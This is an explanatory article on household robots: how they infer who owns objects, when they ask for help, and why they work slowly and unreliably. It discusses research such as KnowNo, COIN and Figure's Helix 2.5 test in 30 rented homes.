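A robot must first identify whose preference counts. The COOL system infers who owns an object by watching how people interact with it. It treats drinking from a mug or using it as stronger evidence than holding it or standing nearby, and it can also classify an object as shared or its owner as unknown. Huber and colleagues tested the system in an office with commands such as "Find Simba's backpack". They ran five kinds of task ten times each, and the robot succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs, depending on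 the task.

One office with a few people and objects is an easy test. Huber and colleagues also ran the system on three hours of a television sitcom, in which people pass things around and change clothes, and it answered 84% of 30 ownership questions correctly. When they deliberately mixed up half of the identities, accuracy fell to 50%. They acknowledge that the system struggles with things people borrow, move or handle only briefly. For example, if the working mother opens the medicine packet every morning and hands her father a tablet, a robot that learns by watching could easily conclude that the medicine is hers.

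### When to ask

The obvious solution is to ask her. But a robot that asks about everything is useless, and one that never asks will sooner or later put the wrong thing in the wrong place. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, proposed a rule for deciding, which they called KnowNo. Their example is a robot that hears "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo works as follows:

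1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next actions. The system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model gives each option a score between 0 and 1, according to how likely it is to be the right one.
3. The system keeps every option whose score reaches a certain threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

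The threshold is hard to set because language models often assign high confidence to wrong answers. Ren and colleagues calibrate it on *N* example scenarios for which they know the right action. For each, they calculate 1 minus the model's score for the right action, so a higher result means less confidence in that action. They then sort the results from lowest to highest and choose an acceptable failure rate, ε. The cut-off, *q*, is the result at position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and the threshold is 1 − *q*.

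With 400 examples and a failure rate of 15%, the position is 341. If the 341st result is 0.7, the threshold is 0.3. The right action scored at least 0.3 in at least 341 of the 400 examples, so it should do so in about 85% of new situations of the same kind. Ren and colleagues set the threshold slightly more cautiously, in case the examples are unrepresentative. The method is a form of conformal prediction, and the guarantee holds even if the language model's scores are poor. A worse model leaves more options above the threshold, so the robot has to ask more often.

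For the glass on the mother's table, the model might give "take the glass to the kitchen" a score of 0.8 and every other option less than 0.3, so the robot takes the glass to the kitchen. For the medicine, it might give 0.45 to putting it in the bathroom cabinet and 0.35 to leaving it where it is. Both scores are above 0.3, so the robot asks what to do.

Robots using KnowNo reached about their target success rate, but only by asking for help often. In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes. It succeeded in 74% of trials, against a target of 75%, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. A mobile robot in an office kitchen asked for help in 67% of its tasks and completed 76%, compared with 51% without help.

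The guarantee also has conditions that a home may not meet. The description of the scene must be correct, the robot must be able to carry out the action, and the person must answer correctly. The examples must also resemble the situations the robot will face, and examples from one family may not apply to another. Ren and colleagues imagined robots collecting examples from the people they live with, but the researchers took between an hour and a half and four hours to label 400, and few families would volunteer to do that.

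The 85% target is an average over all situations, which is a more serious problem for the medicine. A robot could meet the target even if all its mistakes were with tablets. Lowering the failure rate for everything would make the robot ask far more questions about cups and toys. Calibrating medicine separately, with a much stricter limit, would make more sense.

Later researchers have kept the basic idea and looked more closely at what the robot asks. *AmbiK* (2025) provides ambiguous kitchen instructions for comparing methods. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) points out that KnowNo does nothing to make its questions easy to answer. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a language model writes a single polite question that sets out the options.

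*Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) applied conformal prediction to a test almost identical to Wu Yiming's. Its system, COIN, had to identify the owners of 34 objects in a simulated home with a father, a mother and a young son. It was given each person's role and occupation and a week's record of who used what, containing 3,425 events. Some objects had several owners, and people sometimes borrowed things. The results below are averaged over ten trials for the methods that use a language model.

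| Method | Objects with exactly the right owner or owners | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the last user is the owner | 58.8% | None |
| Assume the most frequent user is the owner | 64.7% | None |
| COIN without questions | 57.4% | None |
| Earlier method that asks, without the record of use or family details | 67.4% | About 20 |
| COIN | 98.8% | About 28 |

To reach 98.8%, COIN asked about 28 questions to sort out 34 objects, which is close to one question per object. Without questions, the language model did worse than a rule that assumes things belong to whoever uses them most. A newer model might guess better, but some of these facts can't be guessed. The system also attributed the son's cup to his mother, because its guesses about other objects had reinforced each other.

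An advantage of COIN is that a family should have to answer most of these questions only once, so the burden would be heaviest in the first days and then ease, at least until someone buys new cups or a child outgrows the toys. But a real home has far more than 34 objects. Hashimoto and colleagues also assumed a reliable record of who used what, which a robot that spends much of the day in another room won't have.

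The timing of the questions matters too. In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had people wear smart glasses that let the robot see what they were handling. If someone was drinking from a cup, the robot might ask what they usually drank from it. Eighteen people tidied three sets of five objects in a mock home. In one round they taught the robot whatever they thought it should know, in another it questioned them afterwards, and in the third it asked while they worked. Eleven of the 18 liked the third approach best because they could answer with the object in front of them, though some found the questions disruptive. Overall workload didn't differ significantly between the three. The experiment measured how people experienced the teaching, so it is unclear how much the teaching would improve a robot's housework.

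Even a well-timed question takes up some of the time the working mother hoped to save. She would probably accept an interruption about her father's tablets but resent one about the toy, which a child can always fetch back. KnowNo can't make this distinction because it treats every wrong choice as equally bad. A robot for her home would have to weigh how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is.

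## Why do home robots work so slowly?

The only published timing for the S1 comes from the breakfast in the model flat. On 5 June, 武 asked the robot to fetch some bread and then heat chicken wings in the microwave. The food was on the table just under eight minutes later.

The microwave accounts for some of that time. The reports don't give its running time, but two minutes is a reasonable guess for a few wings, which leaves almost six minutes for the robot's own work. Heating food alone takes more than ten steps, and the bread might bring the total to fifteen, or about 24 seconds a step. A person could probably do all of them in a minute, plus the two minutes of waiting. If these guesses are right, the S1 took two to three times as long as a person to make the whole breakfast, and about six times as long when the microwave's running time is excluded.

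Nobody has published a breakdown of those six minutes, but researchers have measured where similar robots lose time. Several of the causes have little to do with how well a robot understands its task.

### Standing still to compute

The network that controls a home robot typically takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds to turn a picture into a movement, according to *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). That is too long to wait before every tiny movement, so the network produces a short batch of movements at once. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) describes the simplest arrangement, in which the robot carries out part of the batch and then stands idle until the next one is ready.

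*Same Path, Less Time* (Fuyi Chen, 2026) gives the example of a robot that makes 20 small movements a second and pauses after every eight while its model, π0.5, calculates. Each calculation takes about 150 milliseconds, as long as three movements, so the robot spends 27% of its time standing still.

GigaAI's model may be slower. *GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun et al., 2026) reports 0.221 seconds per calculation. If a robot stopped to compute between batches as short as those in Chen's example, it would be still for more than a third of the time. GigaAI also tried a design that took only 0.073 seconds, but kept the slower one. The faster design cleared a desk in 20% of trials, compared with 50% for the slower one, and folded a shirt in none, compared with 30%. It is unclear whether the S1 was running this model in June, two months before the paper came out, or whether the S1 stops to compute at all.

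Longer batches would mean fewer halts, but the robot would act on an old picture for longer. If somebody nudged a glass, the robot would reach for where the glass used to be.

Halting can't be the main reason breakfast took so long, though. Even if the S1 stood still for a third of its six minutes, it still spent four minutes on handling, compared with one minute for a person.

### Copying slow operators

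People who steer a robot by remote control tend to move slowly and carefully. A network that learns by imitating them copies their pace as well as their movements. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) treats this as the primary cause of slow robots. The trainers at the Hubei innovation centre also steer robots this way, so the S1 is probably slow partly for this reason.

Training only on the fastest demonstrations barely makes a robot faster. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) tested this with DROID, a collection of remote-control recordings. The fastest recordings ran at 1.5 times the pace of the whole collection, but the model trained on them was only 1.07 times as fast as one trained on all the recordings.

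Playing every movement back at double speed causes a different problem, because the gripper takes just as long to close however fast the arm is moving. Chen calculates that at double speed the arm can get about 40 millimetres ahead of its plan while the gripper closes. That is roughly the size of the objects in the test, so the gripper would miss them.

Faster methods therefore speed up the robot only where it is safe. *DemoSpeedup* accelerates the arm's approach through free air but keeps the original speed for picking things up. *SAIL* (2025) adjusts the speed to the complexity of the movement, and real robots using it ran up to 3.2 times as fast as their demonstrations.

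*Retiming Robot Demonstrations* instead takes its timing from people who did tasks with a handheld device, which is quicker than steering a robot. On 120 simulated tasks, its model ran 2.4 times as fast, with 52% less jerk than one that the researchers had sped up evenly. It stacked three cups into a pyramid in about 3.5 seconds, while *SAIL* took 14.7 seconds and succeeded less than half as often. Gains of this size suggest that much of the slowness comes from training and that the motors could go faster.

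### Caution, second tries and one thing at a time

Moving below full speed makes a robot safer in a home. In *Do androids dream of domestic feats?* (Hou, 2026), Chang Ning, who works on robot simulation, says that humanoid robots can weigh more than 100 kilograms and will injure a person or pet they fall on. A moving arm's energy rises with the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter. Limits on contact force near people therefore also limit a robot's speed. GigaAI hasn't published a speed limit for the S1, but the robot may be moving slowly on purpose for some of the six minutes.

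Robots also lose time on mistakes that they correct without help. A robot misses a grip and tries again, or does something that leaves the scene looking much as it did before. Ye and colleagues show an example of the second problem. The robot saw only the current picture, which resembled an earlier stage of the task, so it kept repeating the same action. When they gave the network a short memory of recent pictures, the robot moved on to the next step. They show this in a single comparison and don't report how often it happens.

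Another of their experiments gives a better idea of how much time is lost. They tested four versions of their system on folding clothes, and all four succeeded every time. The basic version took 107 seconds on average. A version that also received a world model's picture of the next stage, and its estimate of whether the work was progressing, took 75 seconds. Since both versions always succeeded, the 32 seconds saved probably came from fewer hesitations and wrong turns. That is 30% of the original time, the same share as the halts took up in Chen's example.

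Cloth is hard for robots to handle. A T-shirt lands in a slightly different heap each time, and a robot often has to handle the fabric before it can plan a fold, as Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?* explains. Many robots then pick up one point of the fabric and put it down at another along a path fixed in advance, so they can't adjust if the fabric bunches up halfway. In one test of folding a cloth in half, such a method scored 0.41 on a scale where 1 is a perfect overlap, while a method that kept checking the cloth and changing its path scored 0.83.

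The order of the steps also added time. A person would start the microwave first and fetch the bread while it ran. If fetching the bread took the S1 a minute and a half, this change would cut the breakfast to about six and a half minutes without moving the arm any faster. Wu did ask for the bread first, though, so the robot may just have been following the order of the request. In the model flat, GigaAI had chores done at the same time by giving the laundry to a second robot.

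### How long does a finished chore take?

The length of one attempt is only half of efficiency, because a robot that often fails has to start again. Throughput, or successes per hour, takes account of both. Suppose that each attempt takes a time *T* and succeeds with probability *p*. The robot then needs 1/*p* attempts on average for each success, so the expected time per finished chore is

*T* / *p*

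and the throughput is the inverse, *p* / *T*.

For example, a robot that spends ten minutes on each attempt to fold a garment and succeeds 80% of the time needs an average of 10 / 0.8 = 12.5 minutes per folded garment. A basket of 20 takes 4 hours and 10 minutes, which is more than half of the S1's eight hours on a full battery. The ten minutes is similar to the time in the garment complaint in Global Times, and the 80% is illustrative.

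Better robots exist, such as Sunday's Memo. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview*, published in July 2026, reports a test in which 99.1% of 785 folding attempts succeeded. A successful fold took 2 minutes and 19 seconds on average, including the robot's own retries. Shorts took about 80 seconds and thin long-sleeved tops about three minutes.

A dry cleaner estimated that a person takes about 20 minutes to fold an average load of laundry (Michigan Public, 2022). The same report covers SpeedFolding, a two-armed robot that Ken Goldberg and colleagues built in 2022.

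| Who folds | Success rate | Garments per hour | Time for 20 garments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative slow robot | 80% | 4.8 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| Robots before SpeedFolding | Not given | 3 to 6 | 3 hours 20 minutes to 6 hours 40 minutes |
| SpeedFolding, 2022 | 93% | 30 to 40 | 30 to 40 minutes |
| Memo, July 2026 | 99.1% | About 26 | About 47 minutes |
| Person | Not given | About 60, if a load is 20 garments | About 20 minutes |

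Memo was slower than a robot from four years earlier, but its test also required it to take each garment from a pile or basket, fold it on a bed in a room it had never seen, and add it to a stack. Robot makers seem to have made much of their progress since 2022 in getting robots to cope with more places and mess, and comparatively little in making them faster.

The formula assumes that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, that the next attempt is as likely to succeed, that nobody has to clear up in between, and that failure wastes only time. Chen calculates how far a robot's success rate can fall before the extra failures cancel out a gain in speed. In the simplest case, where failures take as long as successes, a robot that halves its time per attempt can also halve its success rate and still take the same average time per success. The slow folder above could therefore drop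 from 80% to 40% at five minutes per attempt and still average 12.5 minutes per folded garment. But it would now fail three times for every two successes, when before it failed once for every four. That is tolerable with T-shirts, but a household would want the slower robot to handle wine glasses, which a failed attempt could break.

### What has made robots faster?

A robot that only imitates people can at best do as well as the people it copies. Reinforcement learning can go beyond that, because the robot practises and the training favours whatever worked. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, applied it to folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. Their method, developed at the American company Physical Intelligence, works roughly like this:

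1. The robot attempts the chore many times. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns from the recordings to predict how much longer the robot needs to finish. Each moment that passes costs one point, and a failed attempt costs a large number of points.
3. The system labels each action as good or bad, depending on how much it improved on the predicted outcome.
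4. The main network trains on all the actions with their labels. When the robot goes to work, the network receives the label "good" and produces actions of that kind.

The robot loses a point for every moment it takes, so it learns to be quick as well as successful. Human corrections alone would not achieve this. Amin and colleagues point out that even an expert who takes over can fix a big mistake but can't do much about overall speed.

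Practice more than doubled throughput on espresso and on a button-up shirt, one of the hardest garments, and roughly halved the failures. Throughput on boxes doubled after two rounds of practice. Throughput on T-shirts and shorts rose by 50%. Most of the second round's gain on these garments was in speed, since the success rate had already passed 90% after the first round.

These robots still needed people to judge the attempts, step in and reset the scene. In a home, resetting the scene would mean crumpling the clean laundry so the robot could try again. A company would therefore do most of this training before delivery.

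Newer work has made these gains easier to achieve. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a method that raises throughput on precise tasks with only a few hours of data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), which followed in April, is a single general model that matches the specially trained ones on the same chores and is sometimes faster. The model's instructions can specify how long a task should take, so a designer can ask it to work faster. *SpeedTuning* (2026) uses a lighter form of reinforcement learning to speed up an existing model without new demonstrations.

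GigaAI also has a technique of this type. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026), the company's own paper, reports results about 30% better than the π∗0.6 method on laundry, box packing and espresso. The S1 may have benefited from this technique, but GigaAI has not published a newer time for the breakfast task to compare with June's.

The halts are easier to deal with. The robot can compute the next batch of movements while it carries out the current one, but the new batch is then based on an out-of-date picture. The robot jerks if it switches to the new batch as soon as it is ready. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) addresses this by holding fixed the movements that the robot will make during the calculation and fitting the rest of the new batch to them. However, *FutureRTC* (2026) found that this method still produced jerky and slower motion.

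Chen combined computing on the move with faster movement. Adding an existing speed-up method to a robot that computed on the move had cut its successes from 45 out of 50 to 20, because the system did not correctly track how much of the plan the arm had completed. Chen's method does track this. In simulation, it raised throughput by 33% with π0.5 and by 104% with a smaller model, compared with the best alternative for each. But when the objects were moving, as many would be in a kitchen with a toddler, it did about as well as ordinary computing on the move, so the extra speed brought no clear benefit.

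### Why factory robots are a poor comparison

Hou reports that the first humanoid robots from a training centre in Beijing's Shijingshan district have started factory work at about 70% of a skilled worker's efficiency. At that rate, a home robot would need just under half an hour to fold a load of laundry that takes a person 20 minutes. On the figures above, Memo works at a little over 40% of a person's speed. The S1 handles breakfast at less than 20%, if the guess that a person would take one minute is right.

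The factory robots reach their 70% on work that suits them. They move boxes and sort parts, while senior technicians handle jobs such as tightening precision screws. The boxes vary in size and weight, but the task is the same all day, so engineers can tune one short routine and save time on thousands of repetitions. A home robot might heat chicken wings once a week, so tuning that routine would save far less time.

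Factories also gain from long hours. A robot that works at 70% of a person's rate around the clock does about twice as much as a person on an eight-hour shift, even before counting wages (0.7 × 24 / 8 = 2.1, ignoring time for charging). A family can't use that capacity because it has only one breakfast to make and a limited amount of laundry.

### Does speed matter if nobody is at home?

A robot's slowness matters less when nobody is waiting for it. Even the 4 hours and 10 minutes for a basket of laundry would fit into a working day, and an empty flat gives the robot one less reason to move slowly, at least if there are no pets. Dropping a garment also usually does no harm, the roboticist Ayanna Howard notes, according to *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

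But the robot has to work without help for all that time, because if it gets stuck while the family is out, it stops until they come home. If it gets stuck on one garment in a hundred, it has an 82% chance of getting through 20 garments without help. If it gets stuck on one in twenty, the chance falls to 36%.

Some companies have remote staff step in when a robot needs help. Physical Intelligence (2026) describes specialists doing this over the internet for Weave's folding robots in a San Francisco laundromat. Adding data from Weave's own robots to the training halved the number of interventions per load. In the same report, a packing robot from another company, Ultra, worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that figure is a share of time, an eight-hour shift included about 17 minutes of human help. Weave's home robot, Isaac 1, folds shirts and shorts by itself but needs a remote operator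 for trousers, according to IT之家's *家用机器人Isaac 1发布* (2026). When a robot relies on remote help, its slowness matters because somebody has to be on call for as long as it is working.

The best robots need much less human help. Amin and colleagues' robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and another made espresso for 13 hours. 周 reports that Memo worked without remote control 99.8% of the time in its autumn home trial. There is already a fairly good case for having a slow robot fold laundry while nobody is home.

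Slowness matters much more for the S1's other showpiece, making breakfast. People want breakfast when they get up and a glass of water when they ask for it. If the robot made four breakfasts like 武's for the working mother's family, one after another, the last would arrive about half an hour after the order, and by then the first would be cold.

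## How often do robots finish chores in homes they have never seen?

The Global Times headline doesn't mention reliability, which would matter more than speed to many families. If a robot stops with the laundry half folded, someone in the family has to finish it.

The best evidence comes from a test published in September 2026 by Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots. Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. They finished the whole chore in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, posted four hours of video from the homes.

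### Thirty rented homes

The test used Figure 03, a two-legged robot controlled by a new neural network called Helix 2.5. Earlier versions of Helix could unload dishwashers and tidy rooms, but Figure had trained them on data from the places where they would work, according to Fox (2026) in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*. This time, Figure neither collected data in the 30 homes nor adjusted the network for them.

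박 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, sets out Figure's rules in detail. Before each attempt, people scattered toys over the floor and furniture, put down crumpled towels or messed up the bed. The robot then had to do one of the following:

- put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket;
- fold four towels and put them all in a basket;
- place two pillows and both top corners of the duvet at the head of the bed, and spread the duvet flat.

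Figure gave no partial credit, so a single toy left on the floor meant failure. An attempt also ended in failure if a person had to step in for safety. The robot had one minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes videos in which the robot tidied a room in about a minute and a half and folded four towels in a little over five minutes, so these limits look generous.

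| Chore | Helix 2.5 | Same network without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Making the bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Folding four towels | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying the toys | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| All three | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

The last column is for a network of the same design that had the same training in the three chores. It lacked Helix 2.5's earlier training on Index, Figure's large collection of recordings of people going about everyday activities. Everything else was equal, so the recordings should account for the difference. (Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, gives 9% for the weaker network. Figure's text has the same number, but the counts in its chart work out at 8.3%.)

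The homes were new to the robot, and so were the toys, towels and bedding. Figure used an AI model to look for overlaps between these objects and the training data for the chores, and people then checked the result. But Figure had already trained the network on all three chores in other places, producing a separate version for each. The 56% therefore doesn't extend to a fourth chore, such as clearing the table.

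The number of attempts also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The robot made an average of 14 attempts per home, and a narrow gap beside a bed would affect every attempt to make that bed. The sample for judging how robots cope with new homes is therefore closer to 30 homes than to 420 attempts. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded at least once in every home, but describes the homes in the video as still looking like 30 well-lit show flats. The reports don't mention any residents, children or pets.

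爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) describes the evaluation as blind, presumably meaning that the people who scored an attempt didn't know which network was in control. This would prevent bias in favour of Helix 2.5 over the weaker network. However, Figure designed the test, ran it and published the results itself. Liu Shaoshan, the head of the Shenzhen robotics centre, told 人民日报海外版 that the result still needs independent verification and clearly falls short of the reliability a commercial product needs, but Liu considered it visible progress in generalisation.

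### Are the new homes to blame?

极客公园 reports that two of Figure's competitors were more critical. Tony Zhao, who runs Sunday, the maker of the laundry-folding robot Memo, pointed out that Figure's robot fails nearly half the time and that useful work takes reliability as well as generalisation. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing his own humanoid robot systems, argued that a system generalises only if it works in a new place every time, so Figure's numbers prove that robots trained by imitation can't generalise.

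Zhao is right that a 56% success rate is too low for a product, but Ensslen's definition treats being bad at a chore and struggling in unfamiliar homes as one problem. A robot that fails 44% of the time in every home, including the one where it trained, is bad at the chore but no worse in new homes. To measure how much of the failure comes from unfamiliar surroundings, researchers have to compare the robot with one that has practised in the test home.

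According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, Figure's Helix 2.5 had about the same success rate as the previous version, Helix 02, which had trained on data from the place where Figure tested it. Helix 2.5 also needed only half as much training data for the chore. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* reported a similar result for an earlier model of the same name, which was trained on data from about 104 homes. In new homes, that model performed nearly as well as one trained directly in the test homes, according to Rivière and Denain's *Where Autonomy Works* (2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI.

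If these comparisons hold, unfamiliar homes cause only a minority of the failures, and a robot that had practised in the same living room would still leave toys on the floor. The Figure comparison is loose, because the two versions of Helix differ in more than their training sites, and the reports don't give the older version's success rate. Still, it suggests that the S1 may be unreliable even in the flat where GigaAI trained it for a month.

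Memo's results suggest that a robot can be reliable in a new place, at least at one chore. 极客公园 warns against comparing Memo's July test with Figure's towel folding, because each of Memo's attempts involved one garment and each of Figure's involved four towels. But at 99.1% per garment, Memo would fold four in a row about 96% of the time (0.991⁴ = 0.96), still far above Figure's 62%. Other differences are harder to adjust for, such as Figure's time limit and the difficulty of balancing on two legs. Even so, Memo's results show that new surroundings alone don't have to make a robot fail four times in ten.

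### Twelve steps in a row

Long chores are hard for robots because mistakes add up. A commentary in 人民日报海外版 points out that even carrying a cup of water involves recognising the cup, gripping it, avoiding obstacles, controlling force and handing it over, and that a slip at any point can hurt someone. Heating food takes the S1 more than ten steps.

Suppose that a chore has *n* steps, that each succeeds with probability *p*, and that the result of one step has no effect on the others. The robot finishes the chore only if every step works, and the probability of this is

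*pⁿ*

If the robot can try each step a second time, a step fails only when both tries fail. Its probability of success rises to 1 − (1 − *p*)², so 95% becomes 99.75%. For a chore of twelve steps, this gives:

| Success per step | Whole chore, no retries | Whole chore, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 89% |
| 95% | 54% | 97% |
| 99% | 89% | 99.9% |

A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time would look competent to anyone who watched it for a minute, but it would fail to finish nearly half its chores. Allowing it one retry per step would help it finish more chores than raising its success rate to 99% without retries.

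Tidying toys was the worst chore for Figure's robot, with a success rate of 40%, but it involved about 14 toys. If success with each toy was independent of the others, the same calculation run backwards implies that the robot handled each toy correctly about 94% of the time, compared with only 89% for each towel. The robot was therefore probably better at handling toys than towels, and failed at the toy chore more often because there were more toys than towels.

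By the same calculation, the network without pretraining handled each toy correctly about 81% of the time. Improving that rate from 81% to 94% raised the success rate for the whole room from 5% to 40%. To tidy nine rooms out of ten, the robot would need to handle each toy correctly more than 99.2% of the time, which means making about an eighth as many mistakes per toy as it does now.

These percentages include retries, so Figure counts only the failures that the robot didn't correct. When something goes wrong, the robot can step back, change its stance or walk round to the other side of the bed. In one video that 智东西 describes, it failed to grip the last object, changed its angle and tried again.

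A retry helps only if the robot detects the mistake and can undo it. If it fails to grasp a cup and doesn't detect this, it will carry on to the table with an empty gripper, and if it breaks a glass, it can't undo the damage. The second try may also fail for the same reason as the first. If the gripper slips because the fridge handle is unfamiliar, it will probably slip again. If only half of the failed steps end in a successful retry, the success rate for twelve steps, each with a 95% chance of success on the first try, is 74% rather than the 97% in the table.

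The steps are also not really independent, because an early mistake often makes later steps harder. For example, a crooked first fold leaves a towel in a shape the robot has rarely practised on, so the next fold is more likely to go wrong. The success rate for the whole chore is therefore lower than the formula predicts.

An average success rate can hide large differences between homes. Suppose each step works 99% of the time in half of all homes and 91% of the time in the other half, perhaps because these are darker or more cramped. The average is still 95% per step, and the average success rate for the whole chore rises slightly, from 54% to 60%. But the robot finishes the chore 89% of the time in the easy homes and only 32% of the time in the difficult ones. Figure's 56% average could hide a similar split, and a family deciding whether to keep a robot cares most about the result in its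 own home.

### Which chores are closest to ready?

Rivière and Denain rated robots on six household tasks in February 2026. They mainly warned against assuming that a robot can cope with new places or objects unless a test has shown it. They cited Figure's tidying demonstration as one example of a robot in a setting that looked controlled, with no sign that it could work elsewhere. Seven months later, Figure provided evidence that its robot could work in new living rooms.

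| Task | Rating | Evidence on reliability | New homes or objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | Yes, 50 new items in a new home |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often fails on the first try | Yes, both |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot has done all the parts | New homes for some parts |
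| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits in lab | No robot has removed the bag from an indoor bin or closed it | Not shown |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Spills, and water on the leaves | Not shown |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Mostly unclear | Not shown |

"Validated in lab" means robots have shown most of the necessary abilities in controlled settings with reasonable reliability. It is the highest rating any household task received and is two levels below normal commercial use.

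The S1's two routines fall on different sides of this divide. Folding laundry is one of the chores that robots do best. GigaAI's breakfast routine combines simple heating with clearing the table and loading a dishwasher, so most of it counts as kitchen cleaning. Rivière and Denain note that a new kitchen may be easier for a robot than a familiar dishwasher that is almost full, or a plate with dried-on food. They found no tests of such conditions. Figure's tests in homes didn't cover them either, because none of its three chores involved an appliance or dirty dishes.

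Robots have reached success rates of 99% outside the home. A robot from Dyna Robotics, an American company, folded more than 850 napkins over 24 hours without human help, with a success rate of 99.4%. In a commercial laundry service, the company's robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten business customers in three months, and 99% were good enough. However, napkins and towels for businesses are all much alike, while almost every item in a family's laundry basket presents a different problem.

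Robot software struggles with a wide range of chores even in simulation. The BEHAVIOR challenge is a contest for robot software that uses 50 of the virtual household activities in BEHAVIOR-1K. The 2025 winner scored about 26%, even with partial credit for unfinished tasks. Entrants could train on demonstrations of all 50 activities, and the test mainly changed where the objects and the robot started rather than using unfamiliar houses. The 26% and Figure's 56% measure different things, but the contest suggests that going from three chores to 50 is at least as hard as going from one home to 30.

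### Passing a test once

Some of the most impressive results come from tests that a robot can pass with a single success. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published his "Humanoid Olympic Games", a set of 15 everyday challenges that included opening a door with a round knob, using a key and hanging up a dress shirt. He expected robots to need up to 18 months for the hardest ones, as he explained in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Within about three months, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15.

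The robots had already trained on these chores. Holson describes the method as steering a robot through a task hundreds of times and then training a network on the recordings. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had also trained on those particular locks. Holson said the robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock.

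On average, Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in about 52% of attempts at the Olympic tasks. A robot with that success rate has a 97% chance of at least one success in five attempts, so five attempts would almost always be enough to film a successful one. Figure's robot had a similar success rate, 56%, but its task was harder because it worked in unfamiliar places.

Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, but because of the speed of progress he now says at least six. He still expects reliability and safety to take a long time, and gives the example of Waymo, which had driverless cars on the road in 2009 but didn't sell him a ride until 2024. He also said that each step towards generalisation seems to need about ten times as much data.

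A demonstration in August 2026 raised a different question, namely how long a robot can keep going. Morphi (墨奇智能), a Shanghai company, had its wheeled robot do housework for 15 minutes at the World Robot Conference without human help. 上海杨浦's *杨浦企业墨奇智能亮相世界机器人大会* (2026), an account from the company's home district, describes the routine. The robot cleared rubbish from a table, checked the fridge and restocked it, put wet clothes in a dryer and started it, then took clothes out and folded them. (Most dryers need more than 15 minutes, so the robot probably folded clothes that were already dry.)

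Morphi's network is meant to handle long chores. It keeps a record of its recent movements, the current step and the overall goal, and constantly estimates how far the job has progressed. When progress stalls, it can use a separate planning system. A robot needs something like this to detect that a step has failed, and it must detect the failure before it can benefit from retrying.

The run is weak evidence of reliability because the account gives no success rate. If each step took about 24 seconds, as in the rough estimate for the S1's breakfast, 15 minutes would hold about 37 steps. A robot that got each step right 99% of the time would finish the routine in 69% of attempts, and one that got each right 95% of the time would still finish about one attempt in seven. Morphi had also set up the stand, so neither the room nor the chores were new to the robot, and the objects probably weren't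 either.

A clean run in front of a crowd deserves some credit, because crowds can disrupt robots. At a trade fair in Wuzhen in November, reporters from 人民日报海外版 watched a robot dog fail to show how it finds lost objects because the hall was too crowded. Another robot there was slow to respond or didn't respond at all. Huang Qingqiu, Morphi's chief technology officer, said in Wuzhen that such robots should start in places such as hotels and eventually move into homes. The company doesn't treat its own demonstration as proof that its robot is ready for families.

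### Five chores a day

If a robot with Figure's 56.4% success rate attempted five chores a day, it would leave about two unfinished. It would finish all five on roughly one day in 18 (0.564⁵ = 0.057). Over a week, a person would have to finish or redo about 15 of the 35 chores.

Rivière and Denain suggest that a robot that could do laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability would have a large market. At 90%, a robot doing five chores a day would fail at one about every two days. At 99%, it would fail about once every 20 days, which is probably rare enough for people to stop checking its work.

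Figure's rules count a room as a failure whether the robot left one toy on the floor or a person had to stop it from hitting something. Most parents would be happy with the first result. The reports don't divide Figure's 183 failures into leftovers, overruns and safety interventions, so a family might find the robot much more useful or much more alarming than its 56% success rate suggests.

There is no success rate for the S1, only lists of chores, a promotional video and reporters' accounts. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from GigaAI's trials of GigaBrain-0.7, but those didn't involve making breakfast, and the S1 may not use that model.

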